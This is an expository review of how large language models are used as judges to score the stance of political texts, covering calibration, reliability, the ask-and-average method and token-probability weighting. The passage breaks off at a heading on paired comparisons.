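# Scoring Stance in Text with Large Language Models: Calibration and Reliability

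## What a stance score is and what calibrating it means

A stance score is a number that measures how strongly a text supports or opposes a stated proposition. Political scientists use stance scores to place politicians on policy scales. Other researchers use them to measure the opinions chatbots express, or to track the positions of artificial participants in a simulated debate. In earlier work, human coders scored the texts, or researchers trained software to do it for one topic at a time. The results were more often labels such as "for" and "against" than numbers. Many researchers now instead use a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. The researcher gives the model a text, a proposition and a scale, and it returns a number.

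A model that scores stance is called a judge, and the proposition it scores the text's stance on is called the target proposition. The judge's raw scores can be too high, cluster on a few values, or be too extreme for moderate texts. Researchers therefore calibrate the scores, which means adjusting them to correct systematic differences from people's ratings of the same texts. Much of the evidence on calibration comes from a related task, grading the quality of answers, so the results may not hold for stance.

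### Stance and what people confuse it with

*Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) defines stance as how an individual would answer a proposition. Detecting it means working out what a human reader who knows the context would take the text to express. The proposition has to be chosen first, because a text has no stance by itself. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example of a tweet saying that the pregnant "are more than walking incubators". The tweet counts as in favour if the target is "legalization of abortion", but against if the target is "pro-life movement".

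Sentiment, the positive or negative feeling in the language, is the most common substitute for stance, but a poor one. Burnham gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", a cheerful sentence that opposes Trump. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives an example of the reverse, "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy. In *Stance Detection on Social Media*, AlDayel and Magdy (2020) compared the two in 4,063 tweets labelled for both sentiment and stance. The association was 0.12 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and only about 35% of the tweets in favour of their target had positive sentiment.

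Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko tested how well sentiment can substitute for stance. They took the correct sentiment label for every tweet and converted it to a stance label using whichever mapping worked best for each target. This idealised system reached an F-score of 57.2 out of 100. The F-score combines the share of the system's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A simple classifier trained on words and characters reached 69.0, and always giving each target's most common label reached 65.2.

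A stance score also doesn't measure whether the proposition is true. "The Moon landings were staged, and the footage proves it" fully supports the proposition that the landings were staged, so it should score at the top of the scale even though the proposition is false. Some systems use a similar-looking number to express degree of belief in a claim rather than a text's position on it. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), a claim's "strength" of 0.9 means there is roughly a 10% chance that the claim is wrong.

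Argument quality causes more trouble, because "how strongly does this text support the proposal?" can refer to how fully the text endorses the proposal or how well it argues for it. "Build the railway, because trains are prettier than buses" endorses the railway without reservation but gives almost no reason for it. One reader would put it near the top of a support scale, and another, thinking of evidence, would put it near the middle. *Belief Engine* (2026), a system for simulated debates, avoids the problem by storing an argument's direction and strength as separate values.

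The stance a text expresses can differ from its author's private belief. A spokesman who writes "On behalf of the party, I recommend a yes vote" may intend to vote no. In *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish stance, a public statement of an evaluation, from attitude, which is private. They also argue that researchers should care more about the person than about the message, which is right for some purposes. But a judge that sees one text can score only what the text expresses, and inferring what the author thinks requires further evidence.

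A text that gives no clue about its writer's stance is hard to place on a scale. "Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses" is neutral about Clinton, while a tweet about the weather gives no clue either way. Mohammad and his co-authors offered their annotators both options, but the annotators marked fewer than 1% of the tweets as neutral, so the researchers merged the two into a single class, "neither". On a numerical scale with no option to decline, both kinds of text get the midpoint score, which doesn't distinguish between them.

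People also disagree about what a text expresses, often because they know different things. Burnham cites two tweets from one dataset that both cheer on Univision, a broadcaster that had fallen out with Trump. The annotators labelled one as against Trump and the other as neutral. The human ratings used to assess a judge therefore contain errors too.

### Stance detection before language-model judges

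Early work on automatic stance detection dealt with debates in online forums. *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) describes the competition on tweets that gave the field a common benchmark. The organisers had at least eight people label each tweet and kept only those on which at least 60% of the labellers agreed, which left 4,870 tweets on six targets. Nineteen teams trained classifiers on 2,914 tweets about five of the targets, including atheism and the feminist movement, and tested them on 1,249 more. The best entry, a neural network system, scored 67.82, slightly below the organisers' own classifier, which used words and characters. For the sixth target, Donald Trump, the teams had no labelled examples to learn from, and the best score dropped to 56.28. The need for new labels limited this approach, since each topic required at least 1,000 to 2,000 labelled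 texts by Burnham's estimate. Later models could handle new topics without such training. The first were classifiers that test whether one sentence follows from another, and generative language models came next. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) notes that stance detection still typically uses a fixed set of labels such as favour, against and neutral. Such labels don't show how strong the support is.

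### What the judge does

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) formally describes a judge as a model that receives an input joined to a context and generates an evaluation. For stance, the input is the text and the context is the prompt. A minimal prompt names the target proposition, explains the scale and specifies the answer format: "On a scale from 1 (strongly opposes) to 5 (strongly supports), how far does this text support expanding the railway? Reply with one number."

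The model splits all of this into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose it puts 0.10 on "3", 0.60 on "4" and 0.30 on "5". Under one common setting the program picks the most probable token, and the score is 4. Under another it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so that a second run may well give 5. A third possibility is to ignore the choice and average the numbers, each weighted by its probability:

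0.10 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 = 4.2

This is the probability-weighted score. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) uses it partly because the chosen answers tend to cluster on a few numbers. Asked to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, one of the paper's models answered 1 or 8 for most of the texts. (Negativity differs from stance, though the texts are political.) The probabilities in the calculation describe which answer the model is likely to print and are not yet probabilities of anything about the author.

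The scales vary a good deal. Some researchers ask for one of three labels, against, neutral or for. Others use whole numbers from 1 to 5, or a range of 0 to 100, −1 to 1, or 0 to 1. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, put numerical scales on a common footing with

z = (r − a) / (b − a)

where r is the raw score and a and b are the lowest and highest values of the scale. A 4 on the scale from 1 to 5, a 75 out of 100 and a 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1 all become 0.75.

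The formula makes the numbers comparable, but a judge, like a person, may still treat the scales differently. Jo and her co-authors cite a survey experiment in which respondents avoided the lower half of a scale more often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. Respondents took the negative numbers to mean an opposite quality, but took 0 on the other scale to mean only the absence of the quality. This matters for stance because it has two poles. A judge that scores from 0 to 1 may treat 0 as outright opposition or as no support, and only the prompt can specify which is meant.

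### Three readings of "support 0.7"

Even on a well-described scale, a score of 0.7 can mean different things. The most natural reading is strength of support, where the text clearly favours the proposition but doesn't fully endorse it. The score can also be the probability that the author agrees at all. This is closer to the older labelling task, whose goal *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes as finding whether the author is most probably for, against or neutral. The score can also be a share of readers. In the toxicity data that Jo and colleagues use, up to ten people rated each comment, and its score is the proportion who called it toxic or very toxic.

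The sentence "On balance, I lean towards the railway" might have a strength of 0.65, but the probability that the author favours the railway is close to 1, and so is the share of readers who would see support. "Oh good, another railway" may be sarcastic. If six readers in ten take it as a complaint, the share who see support is 0.4. A strength of 0.4 would mean that the author is nearly neutral, and possibly none of the ten readers think that. A judge that returns 0.4 could therefore be right about the share but wrong about the strength.

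Published systems do not always distinguish strength of stance from probability. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) simulates a town debate in which a judge scores each remark from 0 to 1 for how strongly it supports expanding rail over keeping the roads. In the prompt, the score is named "p_plus", as if it were a probability, but the human labels used to adjust it are grades of strength, with 0.8 for a clear but not absolute lean. The simulation runs well on such scores, but it would be a mistake to read 0.8 as meaning that four in five speakers hold the view.

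### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which a procedure gives the same result on repeated trials, and validity is the extent to which that result measures the right quantity. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) calls reliability a prerequisite for validity. A score that changes at random from run to run cannot closely track any quantity. But reliability does not guarantee validity, since a judge that returned 0.5 for every text would be perfectly reliable without measuring stance.

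In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had a language model score 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation for three kinds of concern, such as concern about safety. Five separate runs agreed almost completely, but the scores correlated at only 0.03 to 0.18 with the same organisations' survey answers. These scores measured concern rather than stance, and the low correlations don't show that the model misread the texts, since organisations may write one thing in public and answer differently in a questionnaire. They do show that the scores can't substitute for the survey answers, which more identical reruns would not have revealed.

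### Order, level and distribution

"The right number" can mean that the judge puts texts in the right order, that it gives each text the right level, or that its scores over many texts have the right distribution. A small example shows how far these come apart. People rate five texts 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for support. The judge gives them 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95. The order is perfect. The average is perfect as well, 0.5 in both cases. Yet the judge pushes every text except the neutral one outwards, and misses the two moderate texts by 0.2 each. The usual measures react quite differently:

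| Measure | What it computes | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | Agreement in order, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 1 |
| Mean absolute error | The average gap between score and rating, ignoring its direction | 0.10 |
| Root mean squared error | The square root of the average squared gap, which gives large misses more weight | 0.13 |
| Expected calibration error | The average gap between mean score and mean rating within groups of similarly scored texts, weighted by group size | 0.10, with the scale cut into thirds |
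| Intraclass correlation | The share of variation that comes from differences between texts rather than disagreement between raters or runs | 0.92, in the form that ignores a constant offset |
| Kappa (Cohen) | Agreement on categories beyond what chance would produce; 1 is complete | 1, with the scale cut into thirds |

This judge's scores give the correct counts of supporters and opponents, but they would mislead a study of polarisation because they spread about a third more widely than the ratings do. The expected calibration error also depends on how the texts are grouped, and it would be zero if all five were in a single group.

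Calibration for level means that, among all texts to which the judge gives a certain score, the average human rating equals that score. If the pattern in the example held over a large collection, texts with a score of 0.9 would average 0.7 with human raters, so the judge would be miscalibrated at that score. Replacing each score with the average human rating for texts with that score would fix this, so 0.9 would become 0.7. This correction doesn't change the order of the texts, so a judge that orders them wrongly needs a different fix. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) calibrated scores on five collections of answer-quality ratings and found that the median rank correlation between judge and people was 0.494 both before and after.

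Calibration for distribution requires the share of texts below any given score to equal the share that people place below it, but they need not be the same texts. This is enough to estimate how many speeches are strongly opposed, but it doesn't guarantee that the score for any one speech is right. A judge that gave the five texts 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 would match the human distribution exactly, even though it reversed the sides.

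*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026), which deals with answer quality, describes the opposite case, a corrector that gives every item the average rating. It would score each of the five texts 0.5. These scores are calibrated for level, since texts with a score of 0.5 do average 0.5, but the mean absolute error is 0.24 and the distribution has shrunk to a single value. Scores can therefore be calibrated for level and still carry no information about individual texts.

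Only a judge that scores every text exactly right can meet both conditions. When a judge meets the condition for level, the variance of the human ratings equals the variance of its scores plus the average variance of the ratings among texts with the same score. If the judge is imperfect, that second term is above zero, so its calibrated scores must be less spread out than the ratings. Researchers using an imperfect judge therefore have to choose between the conditions, depending on whether their study is about single texts or the whole collection.

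### Calibrating a strength and calibrating a probability

In forecasting, calibration is checked over many events. If a forecaster gives a 0.7 chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. One day can't show that the forecast was correct, because it either rains or doesn't. But a score for how strong a stance is can be checked on a single text. If people rate the text 0.7, a score of 0.7 is correct and a score of 0.9 is 0.2 too high.

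Checking a strength score as if it were a probability can make an accurate judge look wrong. Suppose a judge reproduces human strength ratings exactly, but a researcher converts those ratings to yes or no, counting everything above 0.5 as yes. Every text with a score of 0.7 then counts as supportive, so the frequency is 100% and the judge appears to be off by 0.3. "Correcting" this would push moderate texts to the extreme and destroy the information about strength that a stance score is meant to provide.

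Expected calibration error can be used whether a score is read as a probability or as a strength of stance, provided the labels match that reading. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which concerns the relevance of search results, examines whether a score behaves like the probability that one annotator rates a document useful or better. That outcome is yes-or-no, so the forecasting logic applies. Akbar and colleagues compute the error on graded stance labels, where it measures a gap in average strength. They report that adjustment cut it from 0.101 to 0.052 for one of their judges, based on 20 test remarks labeled by one annotator.

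Some authors use "calibrated" even more loosely. *PRECISE* (2026), another paper on search, calls a judge ideally calibrated when relevant items score close to 1 and irrelevant ones close to 0. This definition describes how well the scores separate two classes. If applied to stance, it would favor a judge that gave 0.95 to both lukewarm and fervent supporters.

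## The case for asking a model directly and averaging

The simplest way to get a stance score is to ask a language model for one and use the number it returns. Researchers who favour this approach argue that a capable model has learned from so much political writing that it can already tell a mild position from a radical one. On this view, the model therefore needs no labelled examples of the topic, and its scores need little or no adjustment. The model will misjudge some texts, but these researchers expect most of the errors to cancel out when they average its scores over many texts by the same politician or party.

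Earlier methods for placing texts on a scale mostly counted words, which reveals little about how strongly a text takes a side. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, compare two pro-worker sentences. In one, Marx likens capital to a vampire that feeds on living labour. In the other, from 2019, the UK's Liberal Democrats promise an independent review of how to set a living wage. Readers can easily see that Marx's sentence is far more radical, but a word count may not show it. Benoit and colleagues claim only that a language model's output can serve the same purpose as a person's reading, not that the model reads as a person does.

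Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, describe the simplest form of the method and test it with models available in mid-2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Their evidence comes from political texts rather than graded answers. But three of their four tasks place texts or politicians on an ideological scale, such as left to right. Only the fourth measures stance on a specific proposal.

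### How the method works

The prompt for a tweet describes the author as a member of the US Congress and includes the question "Where does this text stand on the 'left' to 'right' wing scale?" The model has to answer with a number from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), without explanation. The prompt doesn't define left or right and contains no examples.

If the text has no political content, the model should answer "NA". This matters a lot when scores are averaged. Suppose a manifesto has 300 sentences on the economy, which all score 80, and 700 on other subjects. With the "NA" option, its economic score is 80. If the model had to give the other 700 sentences the midpoint of 50, the average would fall to 59 and the party would look moderate.

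Le Mens and Gallego set the temperature, which controls the randomness of token choice, to 0, so a second run should give nearly the same score. For longer documents, they have the model score each sentence separately and average the scores, leaving out every "NA". A politician's score is the average of the scores for their tweets. Averaging also reduces heaping, the clustering of a judge's answers on a few numbers, because the mean of many scores can fall between those numbers.

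A plain average gives every scored text the same weight, and there are other ways to combine them. Burnham (2023), in *Semantic Scaling*, treats a person's texts more like answers to a survey. A language model labels each text for whether it expresses a particular opinion, and a statistical model estimates the person's position from the counts. The probability that a given text by this person is a conservative text about a given topic is

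p = 1 / (1 + e^−(δ + αθ))

where θ is the person's position, δ sets how common such texts are, and α measures how sharply the topic separates conservatives from liberals. If both sides write about a topic in the same way, α is near zero and the topic hardly affects the estimate. In a plain average, texts on that topic would pull everyone towards the same value. The drawback of Burnham's approach is that a yes-or-no label discards the strength of each text, which a score from 0 to 100 keeps.

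### Four tests on political texts

For the test on single tweets, Le Mens and Gallego recruited 597 US residents online and had each of them rate 30 tweets by members of Congress on a slider from 0 to 100, without knowing who had written them. About 20 people rated each of the 899 tweets, and their average rating is the benchmark. GPT-4's scores correlated with it at 0.90, GPT-4o's at 0.92 and GPT-4 Turbo's at 0.94. GPT-4's result is the most informative because the tweets were written after its training data ends, so it can't have memorised them. Weaker models did much worse, with GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.76 and the smallest Llama 2 model at 0.18, so the argument depends on using a capable model.

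These correlations cover only the tweets that each model scored. GPT-4o answered "NA" for 342 of the 899, and GPT-4 Turbo for 430. The raters were also more likely to mark those tweets as "not applicable", which suggests that the NA answers were sensible. But leaving those tweets out makes comparisons with other methods less even. BERT, an older language model, reached 0.78 after being trained on about a million tweets to recognise the author's party, but it had to score all 899 tweets, including those with hardly any politics in them.

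The test on senators used 100 random tweets from each of 98 members of the 2021–2023 Senate. It compared the models' scores with a standard estimate of each senator's position based on roll-call votes. This is in one respect harder than matching another reading of the same tweets, because the benchmark reflects what the senators did. The correlation for the best models was again above 0.90.

For longer documents, Le Mens and Gallego scored 18 British manifestos on economic policy and on social policy. The manifestos were those of the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats at the six general elections between 1987 and 2010. The benchmark was political scientists' sentence-by-sentence coding of the manifestos for an earlier study. The best models matched this benchmark about as closely as crowd workers had. A version of BERT trained on some 98,000 of the crowd workers' ratings did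 no better than those models, which supports the claim that a capable model needs no labelled examples.

The remaining test is the closest to stance detection proper. In 2010 the European Parliament debated whether to let state subsidies for uncompetitive coal mines end in 2014 or to extend them. The 36 speeches were in 10 languages, and the models scored each sentence in its original language from 0 (extremely anti-subsidy) to 100 (extremely pro-subsidy). The prompt was much longer than in the other tests, explaining the debate in English and giving examples of arguments on each side. Crowd workers had earlier coded the speeches using official translations in six languages, and the benchmark is the average of the six results. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.93 with this benchmark.

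### What one model score is worth

Le Mens and Gallego also estimated how many people's ratings one model score can replace. For each of the 598 tweets with at least 15 ratings, they set aside one person's rating at random and tried to predict it. Another person's rating correlated with it at 0.55, and the average of 14 people's ratings at 0.72. GPT-4o's score correlated at 0.70, about the same as the average of six or seven people's ratings. Other leading models matched about five people, and the figures were mostly lower within each party. The researchers conclude that a score from one of the best models is worth about four or more human coders.

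The people in this comparison were members of the public with no instructions about what left and right mean, so the result doesn't show that a model can replace four trained coders. The comparison with BERT is more even here because tweets with little political content are no longer included. BERT reached 0.63, equivalent to three people, so it still does worse than GPT-4o, but by less than the earlier figures suggest.

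Scoring the 900 tweets with GPT-4 cost $1.50, while the nearly 18,000 human ratings cost £1,626, or about 9 pence each. A fairer comparison is with four ratings per tweet, the number that one model score is supposed to replace. Those would have cost about £330, still far more than GPT-4. Model prices have since fallen. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna, a current low-cost OpenAI model, costs $0.019 per 1,000 sentences at standard prices. At that rate, scoring all 18,263 sentences of the British manifestos for economic policy would cost about 35 cents.

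### Differences between parties and within them

A judge's scores can correlate highly with human ratings across a whole legislature even if they measure stance poorly within each party. Suppose people rate one party's tweets at 0.25 on average and the other's at 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each party and equal numbers of tweets. A judge that gave every tweet from the first party one score, and every tweet from the second a higher one, would correlate with the ratings at 0.93 but couldn't distinguish a moderate Democrat from a radical one.

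Le Mens and Gallego address this objection by reporting results for each party separately. GPT-4o's correlation on tweets drops from 0.92 overall to 0.68 among Democrats and 0.66 among Republicans. GPT-4o is therefore clearly doing more than recognizing party, and its within-party correlations are higher than BERT's 0.44 and 0.56. Not every model with a respectable overall correlation does as well within parties. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correlation is 0.76 overall but only 0.27 among Democrats.

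Part of their reply is that people also find these distinctions hard. Within the Democratic tweets, one person's rating correlates with another's at only 0.20, while GPT-4o's score correlates with one person's rating at 0.34. The benchmark is also less reliable within a party. The researchers split the raters into two random halves, adjusted for the halves' smaller size, and estimated the benchmark's reliability at 0.80 for Democratic tweets and 0.87 for Republican ones. Even a perfect judge could correlate with the benchmark at no more than the square roots of those figures, about 0.89 and 0.93. Allowing for this raises GPT-4o's correlations to roughly 0.76 and 0.71, so noisy ratings explain some of the drop but not most of it.

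The scores are more reliable within parties when there are many texts to average. For senators and manifestos, the best models' estimates also correlated highly with the benchmarks within each party, although each British party contributed only six manifestos. For single tweets, the researchers asked how typical a tweet was of each party, rather than what its position was, and subtracted one answer from the other. This helped a little, improving some of the correlations within parties while the overall correlations stayed similar. The resulting score measures resemblance to a party, though, which is not quite the same as ideology.

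### Results with newer models

Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the tests on manifestos and coal speeches in 2026, using the published prompts with GPT-6 Luna and with Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that researchers can download and run themselves. The correlations with the human benchmarks were as follows:

| Texts | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-6 Luna (2026) | Qwen3.8-27B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos, economic policy | 0.98 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
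| Manifestos, social policy | 0.94 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| Coal subsidy speeches | 0.93 | 0.947 | 0.905 |

These numbers have changed little in two years, mainly because GPT-4o had left so little room for improvement. But cheap and downloadable models now do about as well as the best commercial model did in 2024, though the speeches in 10 languages are still the hardest case for the smaller model.

Benoit and colleagues tested a related method on a much larger collection, 235 manifestos in 21 languages. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each write a short English summary of what a manifesto said about an issue. Each model then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, once with examples in the prompt and once without, giving 18 scores to average. On most of the six issues, the averages correlated with surveys of country experts at 0.87 to 0.92. To find out how high such a correlation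 could reasonably go, Benoit and colleagues repeatedly split the experts into two random groups. The two groups' averages typically correlated at about 0.90.

Manifestos are old and public, so a model might draw a party's position from its training data instead of the text. Benoit and colleagues checked for this by removing party names from the summaries and having GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated with the originals at 0.99, so the scores evidently don't depend on the names, though a model could still identify some parties from their policies.

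### Why averaging works, and where it stops

The argument for averaging rests on a simple model of a judge's errors:

score = true position + shared error + noise

The shared error is the same for every text. A judge that reads everything as slightly more right-wing than it is has an error of this kind. Noise differs from text to text and is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so it partly cancels when a researcher averages many scores. If the noise in one score has a standard deviation of σ, the noise in the average of n scores has a standard deviation of

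σ / √n

while the shared error remains whole. On a scale from 0 to 1, take noise of 0.2 and a shared error of 0.05:

| Texts averaged | Noise left | Shared error left | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.05 | 0.206 |
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.05 | 0.054 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. The first hundred texts remove about three quarters of the error, and the next 9,900 remove almost none of it. Beyond 16 texts, the shared error is the larger of the two, and a researcher would gain more by finding and correcting it than by collecting more texts.

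The formula also assumes that the noise is uncorrelated across texts. This is doubtful when one person wrote all the texts, because a judge that misses a senator's sarcasm once will probably miss it again. A correlation of only 0.05 between the errors on any two of the senator's tweets raises the noise in an average of 100 tweets from 0.02 to 0.049. Scoring the same tweet 100 times doesn't fix this, because it averages out only the variation between runs, not the misreading.

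An error that is the same for everyone leaves every correlation unchanged, so the high correlations in these studies are not evidence that the scores are at the right level. Such an error is harmless when ranking senators, but it matters when judging whether a party is left or right of centre. An error that differs between groups matters more, because the difference in error then looks like a difference in opinion.

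A gap between model and expert scores can remain after averaging, as Benoit and colleagues found on the issue of whether power should move from central to regional government. The experts placed parties all along the scale, but the models put most of them on the side of decentralisation. Even after averaging 18 scores, the correlation with the experts was much lower than on the other issues. The models had probably not misread the manifestos, because human coders at the Manifesto Project had also found almost nothing in them against decentralisation. It seems that parties which oppose it rarely say so in print, while experts know of their opposition from other sources. The scores may therefore be accurate about the manifestos but wrong about the parties.

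Averaging over several models has the same limit. Benoit and colleagues repeated their analysis with three downloadable models, and the new averages correlated with the old ones at about 0.95, so the result doesn't depend on one company's product. It could still be wrong, because models can also agree by making the same errors, as Denney and DiGiuseppe point out.

### Languages, long documents and new tasks

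Le Mens and Gallego found that some models score some languages more accurately than others, and they warn that this could bias any later analysis that compares countries. If a model scored Polish speeches as 0.05 too favourable to subsidies and German speeches correctly, Polish speakers would appear to favour subsidies more even if the two groups held the same views. Scoring more speeches would make this false difference look more certain without reducing it.

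Le Mens and Gallego make no general recommendation on whether to split long documents. Putting all 100 of a senator's tweets into one prompt worked about as well as scoring them separately. With whole manifestos, the overall correlation stayed about the same for economic policy but fell for social policy, and the results within parties were worse for both. They suggest that scoring by sentence may have an unfair advantage because the human coders also worked sentence by sentence.

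That can't be the whole explanation, because Benoit and colleagues used expert surveys as their benchmark, which don't involve coding sentences, and also got substantially worse results when models scored full manifestos directly than when they scored summaries. The models also answered "NA" far more often with full manifestos, which suggests that they had trouble finding a few relevant sentences in a document that can exceed 150 pages. Newer models may be better at this.

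Le Mens and Gallego warn most strongly against using their correlations as a reason to skip validation on a new task. Denney and DiGiuseppe's results support this warning. They also tested JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. It nearly matched the other models on economic policy in the manifestos, at 0.97, but reached only 0.81 on the coal speeches. A researcher who had checked it only on the manifestos would not have expected the drop.

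## The case for extracting the score another way: token probabilities, paired comparisons and fine-tuning

Averaging helps a researcher who has many texts by the same author. Someone who needs a score for one speech has only the number the model writes, and that number may reflect the model's judgement poorly even when the judgement is sound. The model may distinguish mild support from strong support quite well and still write "8" for both. Some researchers therefore keep the language model but get the score another way. They use the probabilities the model assigns to the possible scores, have it compare texts in pairs, or train a smaller model on pairs that people have compared.

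*The signal is the ceiling* (2026), a paper on predicting people's ratings of an experience from their survey comments, argues that the problem comes from asking a model for a numerical rating at all. If so, rewording the prompt or changing the model would not be enough. The most complete test of the alternatives uses political texts, but it measures fear, negativity and grandstanding rather than stance. Most of the other evidence comes from grading answers.

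### Heaping and its likely causes

Scores can heap heavily on a few numbers. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had Qwen2.5-72B rate 2,100 chatbot answers from 0 to 100, with low scores for answers that endorse harm. The judge used only ten values, all multiples of five, and gave more than four fifths of the answers a 20 or a 30. An answer counted as harmful if it scored below 30, so the harm rate mostly reflected how often the judge wrote 20 instead of 30. A researcher who counts every text above 50 as supportive would have the same problem with a judge that favours 50 and 60.

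Scores of political texts also cluster on a few values. When Jo and colleagues had models score political leaning, between 44% and 67% of the texts landed in the middle category, depending on the scale, and the scores concentrated on the midpoint and on whole numbers. Many of the texts may really be moderate, so this isn't necessarily an error. Clustering is more suspicious when models disagree about which values the scores should cluster on. Licht and colleagues had five models score the same texts from 1 to 9 and measured agreement between each pair of models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For texts about immigration, alpha ranged from 0.08 to 0.78 across the pairs.

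One likely cause is the models' training text. In one large training collection, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about 1 million times each. A model trained on such text may tend toward round numbers whatever it is rating. Licht and colleagues add that training often does not reward models for varying their answers.

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a further sign of this preference when they had a model grade answers on unusual scales. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% of its scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from its scores on a scale from 0 to 5. On scales equally wide but ending in a round number, such as 6 to 7, the figure was about 15%. A preference for familiar numbers would explain the difference, because a model that writes "7" for an excellent answer gives it full marks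 on the scale from 6 to 7 but only 80% on the scale from 6.2 to 7.2.

Some researchers try to prevent heaping through the wording of the prompt. In *CARE* (2026), the prompt for rating simplified sentences from 0 to 100 tells the judge not to "default to 50 or round to multiples of 5 unless warranted". The methods below instead try to recover information that the written number leaves out.

### The probability-weighted score

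The general formula for the probability-weighted score is

s = Σ P(k) · k / Σ P(k)

Here k runs over the numbers on the scale, and P(k) is the probability that the next token is k. The division is necessary because some of the probability may go to tokens that aren't numbers, such as the first word of an explanation.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for 6, 0.3 for 7 and 0.2 for 8. The judge would write "6", but the weighted score is

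0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.7

For another text, the judge might assign a probability of 0.5 to 6, 0.3 to 5 and 0.2 to 4. It would again write "6", but the weighted score is 5.3. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that two different distributions can produce the same written score but different scores when the whole distribution is used.

Weighting scores by their token probabilities helps little unless the model spreads probability across several scores. If an overconfident model puts 0.98 on 6 and 0.02 on 7, the weighted score is 6.02, almost the same as the 6 it would write.

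Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested weighting on answer quality. GPT-4o and three smaller models each picked the better of two answers to a question, and people had compared the same answers. In one set-up, the model scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, and the higher score won. In others, it was given both answers at once. Across all the set-ups, the mean of the distribution was more accurate than its most probable value in 92 of 120 cases.

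The gains were largest for separate scoring. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Nearly all of GPT-4o's gain came from breaking ties. Its written scores tied in 17% of the pairs, and each tie earned half a point. The weighted scores favoured the right answer in 72% of those pairs, which adds about 3.7 percentage points. The result therefore shows that the probabilities contain information about order that heaping hides, but it doesn't show that 6.7 is the right level.

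A finer scale does not replace weighting scores by token probability. When Wang and colleagues extended the scale from 9 points to 99, GPT-4o's written scores tied in 20% of the pairs, slightly more often than before. Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%, which is still high for a 99-point scale.

*Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which scores companies' climate disclosures, also reports that weighting improved the separation between companies on a list of top performers and the rest.

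A similar method asks a yes-or-no question and uses the probability of "yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which assesses whether a model's reasoning is correct, divides that probability by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The resulting score is continuous, whereas a single written verdict has only two values and so produces many ties. For stance, though, the score gives the probability that a text supports a position rather than the strength of its support.

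Researchers who can run the model themselves can get a score without using its output. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes training a simple linear model on the judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. This also gives a continuous score, which researchers can then rescale, but it requires training examples.

### Why reasoning can spoil the distribution

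Wang and colleagues found that letting a model reason before it answers often harmed weighted scores, although many users do this expecting a better judgement. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution on the same benchmark averaged 0.103 when it answered directly and 0.039 when it first wrote a brief explanation. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model settles on one reading of the answer as it writes the explanation, and the score then follows from that reading. If the explanation ends "so this is a fairly strong response", nearly all the probability goes to one number, although a different explanation might have led to another.

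Explanations reduced accuracy most in the smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B's weighted scores were 72.7% accurate with an explanation and 79.3% accurate without one. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed, at 87.4% with an explanation and 88.0% without. Answering directly was better in 30 of the 40 cases in which the judge gave numerical scores.

Explaining usually helped, however, when the judge had to state which of two answers was better. One of the small models fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on a second benchmark when it had to choose without explaining. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers is harder for a model than scoring one, so a weak model needs the reasoning even though reasoning narrows the distribution.

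### Paired comparisons

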